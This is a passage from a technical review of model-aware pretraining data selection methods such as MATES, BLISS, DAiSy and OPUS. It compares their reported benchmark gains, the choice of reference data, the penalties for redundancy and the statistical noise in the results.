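
But BLISS still scores each document separately when it makes the final selection. After each round, the score model rates every document in that round's fifth of C4, and BLISS keeps the top 20%. Two near-copies get almost the same score, so BLISS will usually keep both or neither. Unlike MATES, it adds no randomness that might separate them.

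Hao and colleagues also prove that the score model converges, assuming that the lower level has a single best solution and that the proxy gets closer to it as the iterations go on. Neither assumption is certain to hold for a neural network that takes a fixed number of steps per iteration, so the proof applies more to favourable conditions than to BLISS in practice.

BLISS selects data faster than MATES but needs more memory. In the BLISS paper's measurements, selecting data for the 410-million-parameter model took 5.0 hours with BLISS and 18.0 with MATES. For the 1-billion-parameter model, it took 11.8 hours with BLISS and 30.3 with MATES. Because of its second-order calculations, BLISS's memory use peaked at 49 and 75 gigabytes for the two models, compared with 36 and 64 for MATES.

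### What rests on the proxy

BLISS never measures influence on the main model. Its scores are useful only if the documents that help its 31-million-parameter proxy also help the main model, which is 13 times as large. The KL term is meant to ensure this by pulling the proxy's predictions towards those of the main model, so that the same documents are more likely to be easy or hard for both.

Removing the KL term lowered the proxy's training loss but made the main model worse. Hao and colleagues report that the term improved results by 1.4% on average and by 9.3% on LogiQA, a set of logic questions with four possible answers each. These must be relative changes, because a gain of 9.3 points would mean the version without the term scored about 18%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. The average gain of 1.4% is then about 0.6 points.

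Their other tests changed the training rule, the weights or the size of the proxy. In each, they trained the 410-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens. BoolQ, the set of yes-or-no questions, affects the averages so strongly that the table also gives them without it.

| Version | Nine tasks | Without BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| BLISS with 31M networks | 44.7% | 43.0% |
| Both networks trained at one level | 44.2% | 42.8% |
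| Raw scores as weights | 43.6% | 42.5% |
| BLISS with 160M networks | 43.7% | 42.7% |

(For the 160-million-parameter networks, the paper gives an average of 44.1%, which doesn't match its own task scores.) BLISS does best in both columns. However, Hao and colleagues note that BoolQ strongly affects their averages, and without it the whole range is half a point. Each version also had only one run, so the tests give the design little support, though they don't contradict it.

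Surprisingly, the larger proxy did no better, possibly because it matched the main model less closely, with a KL divergence of 0.15 compared with 0.10 for the smaller one. It may also have needed more than one training step per iteration, as it had in the 1-billion-parameter experiments.

Influence depends on gradients, so two networks can make similar next-token predictions and still respond quite differently to a training step. Hao and colleagues tested the proxy more directly on a smaller problem, choosing the proportions of seven sources such as Wikipedia, books and code. They learned the proportions once with a 134-million-parameter proxy and once with the 300-million-parameter target model itself. The proportions changed similarly for most sources, and models trained on the two mixtures had similar test losses.

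This is encouraging, but the test compared seven source averages instead of millions of documents, and the target was only about twice the size of the proxy. Averaging over whole sources hides differences between the proxy and the target on individual documents, which BLISS has to rank. DsDm's success with small proxies offers some outside support, although those proxies had trained for far longer.

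For main models in the LLaMA family, Hao and colleagues keep the proxy close to the main model in a different way. They first train the proxy to imitate the main model for 240 steps and save a copy. They then drop the KL term from the objective and reset the proxy to the saved copy after every 50 updates of the score model. These resets limit how far the proxy can drift, but they also prevent the method from tracking a weighting's effects for more than 200 proxy steps.

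### When the corpus runs short

The effects of redundancy are easiest to see when a selector can choose the same document again, as DAiSy could when Fan and Jaggi limited it to a pool of 10 billion tokens. Training on that pool in random order, which repeated each document about 3.4 times, performed about as well as training on the full corpus. The limit reduced performance much more when DAiSy selected the documents.

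How much worse it performed depended on $\gamma$, the decay factor for DAiSy's old labels. The middle columns of the table are calculated from DAiSy's settings, with about 207 labelled documents per labelled step.

| Decay $\gamma$ | Steps until a label loses half its weight | Documents the fit effectively uses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 2,800 | 207,000 | Overfits, then partly recovers |
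| 0.99 | 280 | 21,000 | Overfits, then partly recovers |
| 0.9 | 26 | 2,100 | Lowest loss on target tasks |
| 0.1 | 1 | 230 | Loss falls steadily, but less far |

With the two slowest decays, the repetition made the model better at predicting the favoured documents and worse at predicting new text. The loss on general web text dropped sharply once DAiSy turned to documents it had not used before. A $\gamma$ of 0.1 makes the scores respond quickly, but they aren't very accurate because the predictor has fewer documents than its 769 weights. A $\gamma$ of 0.9 avoids both problems, though the best setting probably depends on batch size and corpus size.

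The static baseline, which uses embedding similarity, never recovered. Its scores can't change, so it used only 17% of the documents in the whole run and repeated each about 20 times on average. Its loss on the target tasks rose from 3.385 at 120,000 steps to 3.426 at the end. Following the model's progress clearly helps here, because the model learns little more from a document it has already seen 20 times, however valuable that document was at first.

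### Four penalties for redundancy

Fan and Jaggi then added four penalties, one at a time, to the version with a $\gamma$ of 0.9.

- The count penalty subtracts $0.5\log(1+c)$ from a document's standardised score, where $c$ is the number of times the model has already trained on it. After three uses a document loses about 0.7 standard deviations, and after 15 uses about 1.4.
- The embedding penalty fills each small batch one document at a time and lowers the score of any candidate whose embedding resembles the average of those already in it.
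- The gradient penalty lowers a document's utility if its gradient points the same way as the gradient of the rest of its batch.
- The momentum penalty lowers a document's utility if its gradient points the same way as AdamW's running average of past gradients.

The first two change the scores directly. The last two need gradients, which DAiSy has only for documents in training, so they change the labels the linear predictor learns from.

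| Penalty | Loss on target tasks | Loss on general web text | Share of documents used |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.325 | 3.081 | 42.6% |
| Count | 3.352 | 2.934 | 78.5% |
| Embedding | 3.369 | 2.991 | 59.1% |
| Gradient | 3.313 | 3.044 | 49.1% |
| Momentum | 3.305 | 3.043 | 48.5% |

The momentum penalty gave the lowest loss on the target tasks. Fan and Jaggi say it was also best on general web text, but in their figures the count penalty was clearly better there. The two simpler penalties spread training over many more documents, which helps on general web text but dilutes the selection for the target tasks.

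The momentum penalty makes sense because AdamW's running average roughly tracks the direction in which recent steps have moved the parameters. If a document's gradient points the same way, those steps are already lowering the loss on it, and training on it now would add less than its utility suggests. GREATS makes a similar correction for documents in the same batch, and the momentum penalty extends it to earlier batches. The penalty doesn't depend on detecting repeated documents, so it can also discourage selecting different texts that teach the same thing.

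However, the momentum penalty lowers the target loss by only 0.020, while limiting the corpus to 10 billion tokens had raised it by 0.165 compared with DAiSy's run on the full corpus. Each figure comes from a single run. The penalty also requires a second set of inner products, to compare each document's gradient with the average that AdamW stores. This would add about 5% to the training FLOPs, based on Fan and Jaggi's own count for one set, although they say the penalty adds no computation because AdamW already stores the average.

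The static baseline gained more than DAiSy did from a count penalty, which is based on how often the model has trained on each document. The penalty cut the baseline's target loss from 3.426 to 3.362 and raised the share of documents it used from 17% to 50%. DAiSy reached 3.352 with the same penalty. So on a small corpus, this simple count removed much of the difference between a selector that follows the model and one that doesn't.

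## How does the choice of reference data shape what the model learns?

The choice of reference data sets the goal for these methods, because they have no measure of what the model should learn other than its loss on that data. More accurate scores, longer horizons and penalties for redundancy can help a method lower this loss without making it a better goal.

The reference loss is an average over the reference examples, so a document's influence is an average too. If a share $p$ of the reference data comes from set A and the rest from set B, then

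$$I_x = p\,I_x^A + (1-p)\,I_x^B,$$

where $I_x^A$ and $I_x^B$ are the influences of document $x$ on the two losses. This holds exactly for a local probe. Suppose that training on a chemistry lesson lowers the loss on science questions by 0.004 and raises the loss on stories by 0.002. The lesson has an influence of 0.004 if the reference data are science questions, −0.002 if they are stories, and 0.001 if they are half of each.

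Developers also tune static filters toward a target, though they rarely state it. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study from Apple, argues that researchers usually adjust a filter until benchmark scores improve, which makes the benchmarks the target.

### Stories, science questions and instructions

Yu and colleagues compared LAMBADA with two other sources of reference data. One was the training questions of ARC-Easy, the easier part of the ARC science test. They wrote these in two formats, one in which the model gives the letter of the right option and one in which it writes out the answer. The other source was FLAN, a large collection of varied tasks phrased as instructions.

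For each reference set, the researchers took the 410-million-parameter MATES model at step 50,000, measured data influence, and sampled 20% of the documents by those scores. They then trained the model on those documents for a 200-step decay stage. The table gives zero-shot accuracy on three of the nine test tasks and the average over all nine.

| Reference data | ARC-Easy | BoolQ | HellaSwag | Nine tasks |
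|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 42.2% | 59.1% | 41.9% | 45.9% |
| ARC-Easy, letter answers | 42.4% | 58.0% | 41.1% | 45.5% |
| ARC-Easy, answers in words | 43.0% | 58.5% | 40.7% | 45.8% |
| FLAN | 45.1% | 56.2% | 40.5% | 46.0% |

The averages are too close to rank, since each has a sampling error of about 0.45 points. The differences on single tasks are larger. Using FLAN instead of LAMBADA as the reference data raised the model's score by 2.9 points on ARC-Easy, but lowered it by 2.9 on BoolQ and 1.4 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues. Each difference is about twice its standard error. The models therefore have different strengths, even though their averages are similar. Yu and colleagues see the similar averages as a sign that their method is robust to the choice of reference data, which is true only of the average score.

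Surprisingly, using ARC-Easy as the reference data raised the score on ARC-Easy's own test by at most 0.8 points over using LAMBADA, which is within the sampling error. Using FLAN raised it far more.

The format of the reference data also affected the measurements. The share of documents with a positive influence was more than 20% higher for LAMBADA than for the other reference sets. It was also higher for ARC-Easy when answers were given in words rather than letters. Yu and colleagues suggest that LAMBADA's share was higher because it is a word-prediction task, like pretraining. Ordinary web text can make the wording of a right answer more probable, but it rarely teaches a model to answer with a letter such as "C". They also found that reference sets with more widely spread influences tended to give more accurate data influence models, so the choice of reference data affects how well MATES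 predicts influence as well as what it selects for.

The experiment probably understates how much the reference data matter, because the decay stage is short and the model had already trained for 40,000 steps on text chosen for LAMBADA. Nobody has reported full MATES runs with the other reference sets.

### What a correlation across checkpoints can show

To check whether LAMBADA is a good stand-in for the nine tasks, Yu and colleagues recorded accuracy at each checkpoint of the main model. LAMBADA accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.877 with average accuracy on the nine tasks. Accuracy on ARC-Easy and on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, correlated less strongly with that average, even though it includes both tasks.

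This shows that LAMBADA accuracy rises fairly steadily as the model improves, which is useful in a reference set. ARC-Easy and PIQA may correlate less because their scores are noisier or change less during the run. But most abilities improve during pretraining, and any two measures that improve steadily will correlate, even if improving one does nothing to improve the other.

Data selection depends instead on whether, among models trained for equally long on different text, those that are better at LAMBADA also do better elsewhere. A rough check, calculated here from Fan and Jaggi's scores, gives a Spearman correlation of about −0.3 between LAMBADA accuracy and average accuracy on five other benchmarks, across the nine 124-million-parameter runs in their main comparison. Eight of the nine runs used text selected for those five benchmarks, so the negative value isn't a general rule, but it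 does show that a strong correlation across checkpoints can disappear when the training data vary.

### Narrow and mixed targets

MATES follows DsDm in using LAMBADA as reference data, but DsDm's experiments suggest caution about using it alone. Engstrom and colleagues trained 760-million-parameter models on text selected to improve performance on LAMBADA, SQuAD, Jeopardy trivia questions, or all three. Targeting SQuAD helped most with reading comprehension, targeting Jeopardy with world knowledge, and targeting LAMBADA with language understanding. However, targeting LAMBADA also reduced accuracy on world knowledge below that of a model trained on random text. Targeting all three gave the best overall accuracy.

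The Apple study found a much larger effect. Its method, BETR, compares embeddings of benchmark questions with embeddings of a sample of web documents, and gives high scores to documents that are unusually close to at least one question. A fast classifier trained on these scores then predicts scores for the whole corpus. BETR is a static filter based on resemblance, so it doesn't measure influence, but it makes the effect of the target benchmarks easy to see.

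The study trained 7-billion-parameter models on 140 billion tokens each and tested them on ten benchmarks, including MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, and LAMBADA.

| Target | LAMBADA | MMLU | Ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA only | 75.5% | 26.2% | 52.1% |
| MMLU only | 59.2% | 53.0% | 56.9% |
| All ten | 74.0% | 48.9% | 62.3% |

Selecting data for LAMBADA alone gave the lowest average score of the ten single targets, below the 56.0% of a model trained on unfiltered text. The resulting model's MMLU score was close to the 25% expected from guessing.

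MATES, by contrast, beat random selection with LAMBADA as its only reference set. One likely reason is that MATES selects much less strictly. BETR keeps the top 10% of the text by score, while MATES at temperature 1 draws a sample whose MATES scores are only moderately above average. Selecting by influence may also yield more varied text than selecting by resemblance to a set of stories. Either way, LAMBADA's success in MATES doesn't show that it would be a safe target for stricter selection.

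A broad set of target benchmarks can help with tasks outside it. When BETR targeted 39 other benchmarks, average accuracy on the ten tests was 60.9%, not far below the result of targeting those ten directly. Accuracy on the ten tests did not improve as the target set grew from one benchmark to five, but rose reliably after that.

### Three English targets for DAiSy

Fan and Jaggi gave DAiSy three kinds of reference data for selecting English web text.

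- **Benchmark questions:** training questions, each followed by its correct answer, from five benchmarks (ARC-Easy, the harder ARC-Challenge, PIQA, HellaSwag and SciQ, a set of science questions).
- **Educational text:** 721 web pages that the FineWeb-Edu classifier had graded at least 4 out of 5.
- **A topic-balanced web sample:** 976 ordinary FineWeb pages, spread evenly over 16 topics that a clustering algorithm had found.

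The table compares 124-million-parameter models whose training tokens were selected from a pool 64 times as large. The averages are calculated from the paper's task scores because its printed averages don't match them.

| Reference data | Loss on the five benchmarks | Loss on general web text | Average accuracy, eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random selection) | 3.521 | 2.887 | 44.0% |
| Benchmark questions | 3.040 | 3.278 | 49.0% |
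| Educational text | 3.150 | 3.166 | 47.4% |
| Topic-balanced web sample | 3.568 | 2.920 | 43.7% |

The educational pages contain no benchmark questions, yet they gave about three quarters of the reduction in benchmark loss. This may be partly because DAiSy selected similar text for both targets. Science and academic pages made up 37% of the selected text when the target was benchmark questions, and as much as 41% when it was educational pages. The selections were similar because three of the five benchmarks are science tests.

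The topic-balanced sample gave no gain with any of the three window sizes. Fan and Jaggi treat these runs as a negative control, a test that keeps the procedure but removes the supposed cause of its effect. The runs still used DAiSy's gradients, linear predictor and wide candidate windows, but their target resembled the text that random selection already provides. If DAiSy's gains came from something unrelated to the target, such as generally skipping bad pages, they should have appeared here too.

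Part of the explanation is that a random batch has, on average, the same gradient as the whole pool. If the reference data resemble the pool, the reference gradient is nearly the same as that average, so training on random text already moves the model in the right direction. A selector can still look for documents with unusually high utility, but that didn't help here. Loss on general web text, which this target should have lowered, ended 0.013 to 0.033 higher than with random selection.

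The control therefore supports the claim that the target produces the gains. But it counts against the broader hope that model-aware selection can find web pages from which a model learns more about the web in general, because DAiSy didn't find such pages. The result comes from one run per window size, all at 124 million parameters.

### The price of strong selection

DAiSy becomes more selective as its window widens. Fan and Jaggi report changes in loss, relative to random selection, when the target was benchmark questions.

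| Candidate tokens per training token | Benchmark loss, 124M | Web loss, 124M | Benchmark loss, 720M | Web loss, 720M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.222 | +0.114 | −0.214 | +0.118 |
| 16 | −0.361 | +0.276 | −0.319 | +0.285 |
| 64 | −0.480 | +0.391 | −0.399 | +0.399 |

With the widest window, the 124-million-parameter model's perplexity fell by 38% on the benchmarks, from 33.8 to 20.9, but rose by 48% on general web text, from 17.9 to 26.5.

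The trade-off also gets worse as selection gets stricter. With a window factor of 4, the smaller model's benchmark loss fell by about twice as much as its web loss rose. Increasing the factor from 4 to 64 lowered the benchmark loss by another 0.258 but raised the web loss by 0.277. For the larger model, the same change lowered the benchmark loss by 0.185 and raised the web loss by 0.281.

The strictest selection raised loss on general web text so much that a larger model did worse than a smaller one trained on random text. The 720-million-parameter model trained on the selected data had a loss of 2.989, compared with 2.887 for the 124-million-parameter model trained on random text.

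Some of this extra loss is harmless, because general web text includes spam and shop listings that few people need a model to predict well. But web text also covers many ordinary subjects and styles, and a single average doesn't show how much of the extra loss comes from them rather than from spam.

### A balanced target that led to mostly Chinese text

Fan and Jaggi also ran DAiSy on web text in French, German, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and Italian. About half of the tokens in the natural mix were Chinese, and about 5% were Italian. One target consisted of exam questions from two multilingual benchmarks, Global-MMLU and INCLUDE, balanced across the six languages.

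With a window factor of 16, about 80% of the tokens DAiSy selected were Chinese. The average loss on held-out benchmark questions fell for the first 5 billion tokens and then rose. It finished at 3.500, hardly better than random selection's 3.526, while the loss on general web text rose from 2.879 to 3.390.

Only Chinese kept improving, while the held-out losses in the other five languages rose sharply. Fan and Jaggi call this overfitting and attribute it to the excess of Chinese. The problem was mainly too little training on the other five languages. Overfitting usually means that a model has learned its training examples too closely, which is less likely with a pool of 2.27 trillion tokens. If 80% of the 33.6 billion training tokens were Chinese, the other five languages would share about 6.7 billion, instead of almost 17 billion in the natural mix.

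They don't explain why a balanced target favoured Chinese. Languages with equal numbers of questions can still affect the ranking unequally. A document's utility is the average of its utilities for the six languages, and a document mostly helps with its own language. Suppose good Chinese pages have a utility of 0.3 for the Chinese questions and good French pages have 0.2 for the French ones. If DAiSy ranks all the pages in one list, it takes the Chinese pages first. The Chinese utilities could be higher if the Chinese questions produced larger gradients, or if Chinese web pages matched them more closely.

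In principle, a selector that follows the model should correct itself, because French pages should become more useful as the loss on French questions rises. DAiSy may respond slowly because it gets labels only from text it has selected, and it was selecting little French. With a window factor of 64, the loss rose around 10 billion tokens, recovered after 12 billion, and finished at 3.362. This was better than with either of the narrower windows, so the damage didn't simply grow with the strength of selection. Fan and Jaggi conclude that a narrow target requires a careful choice of window. Each setting was run only once, so chance may also explain part of the pattern.

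A target of 256 highly graded web pages lowered the benchmark loss to 3.244, more than a target of benchmark questions did. With the graded pages as its target, DAiSy selected about 25% Chinese and 28% Spanish tokens. A combined target of questions and graded pages, with each language supplying a sixth of the candidate tokens, lowered the loss to 3.185. Those runs changed both the target and the pool, so it isn't clear from them which change helped. Training on random text from the balanced pool gave 3.443, so balancing the pool alone accounts for only a small part of the improvement.

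### Do benchmark scores become less informative?

Using a benchmark's training questions as reference data could inflate the model's scores on that benchmark in several ways, most obviously if the model sees the test answers. Fan and Jaggi guard against this by using only training questions as reference data and evaluating on different questions, and they say that the training corpus contains no evaluation data.

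The Apple study tested this risk. Average accuracy was 62.3% when BETR targeted training questions and 62.4% when it targeted the test questions. Removing web text that overlapped with the tests changed the average by only 0.2 points, so leaked answers explain little of BETR's gain. But holding back the test questions doesn't make a benchmark independent of the selection, because the training questions contain almost all the information BETR can use.

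A subtler risk is that the model learns the benchmark's typical vocabulary and subjects without becoming more capable in general. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, selected text using nothing but word frequencies. If $Q(w)$ is the frequency of word $w$ in the benchmark and $P(w)$ its frequency in the corpus, they calculate

$$-\sum_w Q(w)\log P(w),$$

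which is lower when the corpus often uses the benchmark's words. Their filter removes the documents that raise this number most.

Kim and colleagues kept the fifth of FineWeb-Edu that best matched seven benchmarks, including all five that DAiSy targeted, and trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 70 billion tokens. Average accuracy on the seven rose from 59.1% to 61.9%. On four other tasks it rose from 42.6% to 43.4%, a gain smaller than the variation between training runs. In a similar test on another web corpus, DCLM, accuracy on the seven rose by 4.1 points, and 3.4 points of that gain remained after they removed documents that shared long word sequences with the benchmarks.

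A filter that ignores word order and meaning can therefore add several points to a targeted benchmark. Kim and colleagues link this to the usual way of scoring multiple-choice questions, which takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. A model that has seen more of a benchmark's vocabulary predicts those words better. The gains are weak evidence of broader ability, though they have some value because knowing the words of school science is part of knowing school science.

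Choosing data to match a narrow set of benchmarks can also hurt performance on others. In longer runs of 1.4 trillion tokens, the BETR model trained on data matched to the ten benchmarks scored 66.5% on them, while a model trained with a standard quality filter scored 64.8%. On the 39 other benchmarks, the BETR model scored 44.2% and the filter-trained model 46.3%. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* calls this an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it.

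Fan and Jaggi kept the tasks OpenBookQA, WinoGrande and LAMBADA out of their target as a check. OpenBookQA contains elementary science questions, and in WinoGrande the model must pick which of two people or things a word refers to.

| Model and window factor | Five targeted tasks | OpenBookQA | WinoGrande | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M, random selection | 49.7% | 17.0% | 53.0% | 33.8% |
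| 124M, DAiSy, 16 | 54.6% | 21.8% | 52.0% | 34.6% |
| 124M, DAiSy, 64 | 57.0% | 23.6% | 52.4% | 30.7% |
| 720M, random selection | 55.3% | 19.8% | 54.1% | 42.9% |
| 720M, DAiSy, 16 | 61.1% | 24.6% | 54.2% | 45.1% |
| 720M, DAiSy, 64 | 62.5% | 25.6% | 54.1% | 37.6% |

OpenBookQA improved clearly, but it is hardly an independent check because it is so similar to the ARC questions in the target. WinoGrande stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing, so its results are not very informative. LAMBADA is the most informative of the three. Its score rose slightly with moderate selection but fell at both sizes with the strictest selection, even as the targeted scores kept rising. Someone who looked only at the five targeted benchmarks would have chosen the widest window and missed the decline on LAMBADA.

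The runs with educational pages as the target are a fairer test, because none of the eight tasks supplied reference data. With the widest window, the 124-million-parameter model's average accuracy still rose by 3.4 points. But nearly all of the increase came from the four science tests, and accuracy on LAMBADA fell from 33.8% to 28.2%.

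## How much better are the resulting models?

In most published comparisons, models trained on selected text score higher than models trained on the same amount of random text. For MATES, Group-MATES, BLISS and OPUS, the gain is usually between half a point and two points of average accuracy. DAiSy gains more on the benchmarks it targets. The gains are harder to judge once the comparison includes a good static filter and accounts for the compute used for selection and the variation between training runs.

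### MATES against random text and static filters

Yu and colleagues trained each model on 25 billion tokens of C4 and averaged its zero-shot accuracy over nine tasks. The FLOPs are in units of $10^{19}$ and include the compute used to select the data.

| Selection | Accuracy, 410M | FLOPs, 410M | Accuracy, 1B | FLOPs, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 44.5% | 6.35 | 46.4% | 17.67 |
| DSIR | 44.3% | 6.35 | 46.3% | 17.67 |
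| LESS | 44.6% | 246.35 | not run | not run |
| DsDm | 44.9% | 10.72 | 46.7% | 22.04 |
| QuRating | 45.2% | 26.35 | 46.9% | 37.67 |
| SemDeDup | 45.2% | 7.81 | 47.1% | 19.13 |
| MATES | 45.8% | 8.11 | 47.5% | 19.97 |

MATES has the highest average at both model sizes, beating random selection by 1.3 points at 410 million parameters and by 1.1 points at 1 billion. It beats random selection on eight of the nine tasks at the smaller size and on all nine at the larger. The exception is ARC-Challenge, where the smaller models score about 25%, which is what guessing would give.

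SemDeDup, which only removes near-copies, gains 0.7 points at both sizes. That is more than half of MATES's gain, even though SemDeDup uses no information about the model in training or the reference data. C4 evidently contains enough repetition that removing it helps a good deal. The table has no run that applies MATES to the deduplicated corpus, so it doesn't show how much of MATES's gain would remain.

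### Are the gains larger than the noise?

The paper prints an error of 1.3 or 1.4 points beside each average. This is the mean of the nine task errors, and it overstates the uncertainty, because good and bad luck on separate tasks partly cancel. If the task errors $e_i$ are independent, the error of the average for the 410-million-parameter model trained on random text is

$$\frac{1}{9}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{9} e_i^2} \approx \frac{\sqrt{16.1}}{9} \approx 0.45.$$

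The difference between two such averages has a standard error of about $0.45 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 0.63$ points, so MATES's gain is about 2.1 standard errors at 410 million parameters and 1.7 at 1 billion. Averaged over the two sizes, the gain is 1.2 points with a standard error of about 0.45, which would be hard to explain by luck with the test questions alone.

This calculation slightly overstates the uncertainty in the difference, because both models answer the same questions. An unusually easy set of questions would raise both scores and leave the difference unchanged. But the calculation leaves out the variation between training runs. A model retrained with different starting parameters, or with the documents in a different order, would get a somewhat different score.

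The BLISS experiments show how large that variation can be. Hao and colleagues compared BLISS and MATES on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, and both runs began with a round of training on random text. At the end of that round, before either method had selected any data, the two models scored 45.2% and 45.9%. One pair of runs isn't enough to estimate the variation reliably, but a half-point difference between two methods clearly means little.

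On this evidence, MATES probably beats random selection on C4, but its lead over the best static methods is much less certain. It is 0.6 points ahead of SemDeDup and QuRating at the smaller model size and 0.4 ahead of SemDeDup at the larger, and all of these leads are within one standard error.

### How a gain of one point can halve the computation

Yu and colleagues also report that, at 1 billion parameters, MATES reached random selection's final score with 43.3% of the total FLOPs. That matches the computation for the first 20,000 of the 50,000 steps, which take 40% of the random run's computation, plus about 3% for one of the four rounds of selection. So MATES seems to have matched the finished random model after only one stage of training on selected text.

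That is the same result as the gain of 1.1 points, though it sounds more impressive. Accuracy rises slowly at this stage of training, so a small gain corresponds to many training steps. In their OPUS experiments, Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on 30 billion and 60 billion tokens of randomly selected text. In three combinations of model size and optimiser, doubling the number of tokens raised average accuracy by only 0.3, 0.4 and 1.0 points.

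For the same reason, speed-ups are very sensitive to noise. If MATES had scored slightly lower at step 20,000 and needed another stage to catch up, the figure would have been about 66% instead of 43%. A drop in accuracy too small to measure reliably would have cut the speed-up from 2.3 times to 1.5 times.

Slow improvement also means that the extra compute for selection matters little at these sizes. At 410 million parameters, selection adds 28% to the compute needed for plain training. If doubling the training adds 0.3 to 1.0 points, using that extra compute to train on 28% more random text would add roughly 0.1 to 0.4 points, so most of MATES's 1.3-point gain would remain. This is only a rough guide, since the GPT-2 models used a different corpus and different tests.

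### Selecting from a corpus that is already well filtered

C4 is an old corpus with fairly light filtering, so it is easy to improve on. DataComp-LM (DCLM), a standard competition in data selection, is a harder test because its corpus has already gone through rule filters, deduplication and a learned quality filter. The competition also fixes the training settings and the test tasks.

The DCLM core score averages 22 tasks after adjusting each one for guessing. If guessing gives an accuracy of $c$, an accuracy of $a$ becomes $(a-c)/(1-c)$. For example, 40% on a test with four options becomes 20%. The preprint on Group-MATES gives these core scores:

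| Selection | 412M model, 32.8B tokens | 1.4B model, 28.0B tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 21.4 | 29.5 |
| FineWeb-Edu classifier | 21.8 | 29.3 |
| Quad | 22.4 | 29.3 |
| MATES | 22.3 | 30.3 |
| Group-MATES | 23.5 | 30.7 |

(Quad estimates influence for whole clusters of documents and keeps trying different clusters as it learns which are useful.) MATES still beats random selection, by 0.9 and 0.8 points. This is good evidence that MATES does more than remove obvious rubbish, since the DCLM filters had already removed most of it. The FineWeb-Edu classifier, which works well on rawer web text, does slightly worse than random selection for the larger model. It does best on world knowledge but very badly on reading comprehension.

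Group-MATES scores 2.2 and 1.2 points higher than random selection. Yu and colleagues report these gains as relative improvements of 10.1% and 4.2%, which look larger because the adjusted scores are low.

Group-MATES's advantage over MATES is less certain. For the smaller model the lead is 1.3 points, and more than three quarters of that comes from the five symbolic problem-solving tasks, which also dominated the tests of the interaction term. For the larger model, the two methods score almost the same on those five tasks, 20.1 and 20.0, and the overall lead shrinks to 0.4 points. The small Group-MATES model scored 20.5 on the same tasks, slightly more than the large one. A model less than a third of the size shouldn't normally do better, so part of the smaller model's lead is probably luck.

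The conference version, *Group-Level Data Selection for Efficient Pretraining*, reports relative gains of 3.5% to 9.4% for Group-MATES, extending to a 3-billion-parameter model. It also reports that Group-MATES needs up to 1.75 times fewer tokens to reach a given score. The abstract describes these gains as nearly twice those of the best methods that score documents separately.

### BLISS against MATES

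Hao and colleagues followed the MATES set-up closely, with C4 as the corpus, LAMBADA as the reference data and the same nine test tasks. BLISS averaged 45.9% at 410 million parameters, compared with 45.7% for MATES, and 47.9% at 1 billion, compared with 47.5%. They report that the 1-billion-parameter model reached MATES's performance 1.7 times faster.

Neither average lead is large enough to interpret. The individual task scores at 1 billion parameters are somewhat better evidence for BLISS. It beats MATES by 2.1 points on PIQA and by 2.5 points on HellaSwag, which has enough questions to make that difference more than three standard errors. It trails MATES by 2.9 points on LogiQA, where scores are close to guessing and the error is large. However, its HellaSwag lead was only 0.2 points at the smaller model size.

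The 2.8-billion-parameter comparison shows a wider gap.

| Round | Tokens so far | MATES | BLISS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (random text) | 5 billion | 45.9% | 45.2% |
| 2 | 10 billion | 47.4% | 47.6% |
| 3 | 15 billion | 47.6% | 49.0% |

BLISS finishes 1.4 points ahead after starting 0.7 behind. This is the strongest result in its favour, but it doesn't test model-aware selection at 2.8 billion parameters. Hao and colleagues wanted to check that the selected text was good regardless of model size, so they reused the text selected for the 1-billion-parameter model, and neither method measured or predicted anything about the larger one. The result suggests that text selected for one model can also work for a model almost three times as large, which is useful in practice but weakens the case for tailoring the selection to each model.

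In a separate test, a 500-million-parameter LLaMA model scored 45.7% with BLISS and 45.0% with MATES after three rounds. Both runs had the same score after the random round, so the comparison is cleaner, but the difference is small.

### OPUS and the effect of a single task

Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on 30 billion tokens from FineWeb and averaged each model's accuracy over ten tasks. GPT-2 Large has 774 million parameters, and GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion.

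| Model and optimiser | Random | Best static filter | OPUS | Random, 60B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, Muon | 39.72% | 40.20% | 40.25% | 40.13% |
| XL, Muon | 40.29% | 40.74% | 41.75% | 41.29% |
| Large, AdamW | 39.29% | 40.38% | 41.43% | 39.60% |

OPUS scores highest in every row among the runs with 30 billion tokens, and also beats random selection given twice the training. The paper's headline figures are a gain of 2.2 points and an eightfold reduction in computation for GPT-2 XL.

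The result for GPT-2 XL with Muon depends almost entirely on one task, the Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC), which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. OPUS scored 48.1% on it and random selection scored 36.5%. Each question has two possible answers, so both models scored below the 50% expected from guessing. The test has only 104 questions, so the difference between the models is 12 answers. On the other nine tasks, OPUS averages 41.0%, compared with 40.7% for random selection and 41.2% for QuRating.

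The gain with AdamW depends much less on WSC. Without that task, OPUS still leads random selection by 2.2 points, and it does better on eight of the other nine tasks. It isn't clear why the gain is so much larger with AdamW than with Muon, since OPUS corrects its scores for both optimisers.

The experimental design favours OPUS in two ways. Its reference data are web documents chosen for their resemblance to the validation questions of these same ten benchmarks, so the tests are not independent of the selection. The paper also calls its runs compute-matched because they all train on 30 billion tokens, but this excludes the compute used to score candidates. In a stricter test on FineWeb-Edu, OPUS could choose only from pages graded 3, while the competing methods trained on pages graded 4 or 5. OPUS still had the best average for GPT-2 XL with Muon, 45.0%.

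MATES isn't among the baselines. GREATS, the method most similar to OPUS, did worse than random selection in both Muon settings and beat it by 0.4 points with AdamW. GREATS's scores assume plain gradient descent, so these results fit the argument for taking the optimiser into account, although the differences are small in two of the three cases.

### Equal tokens and equal GPU time

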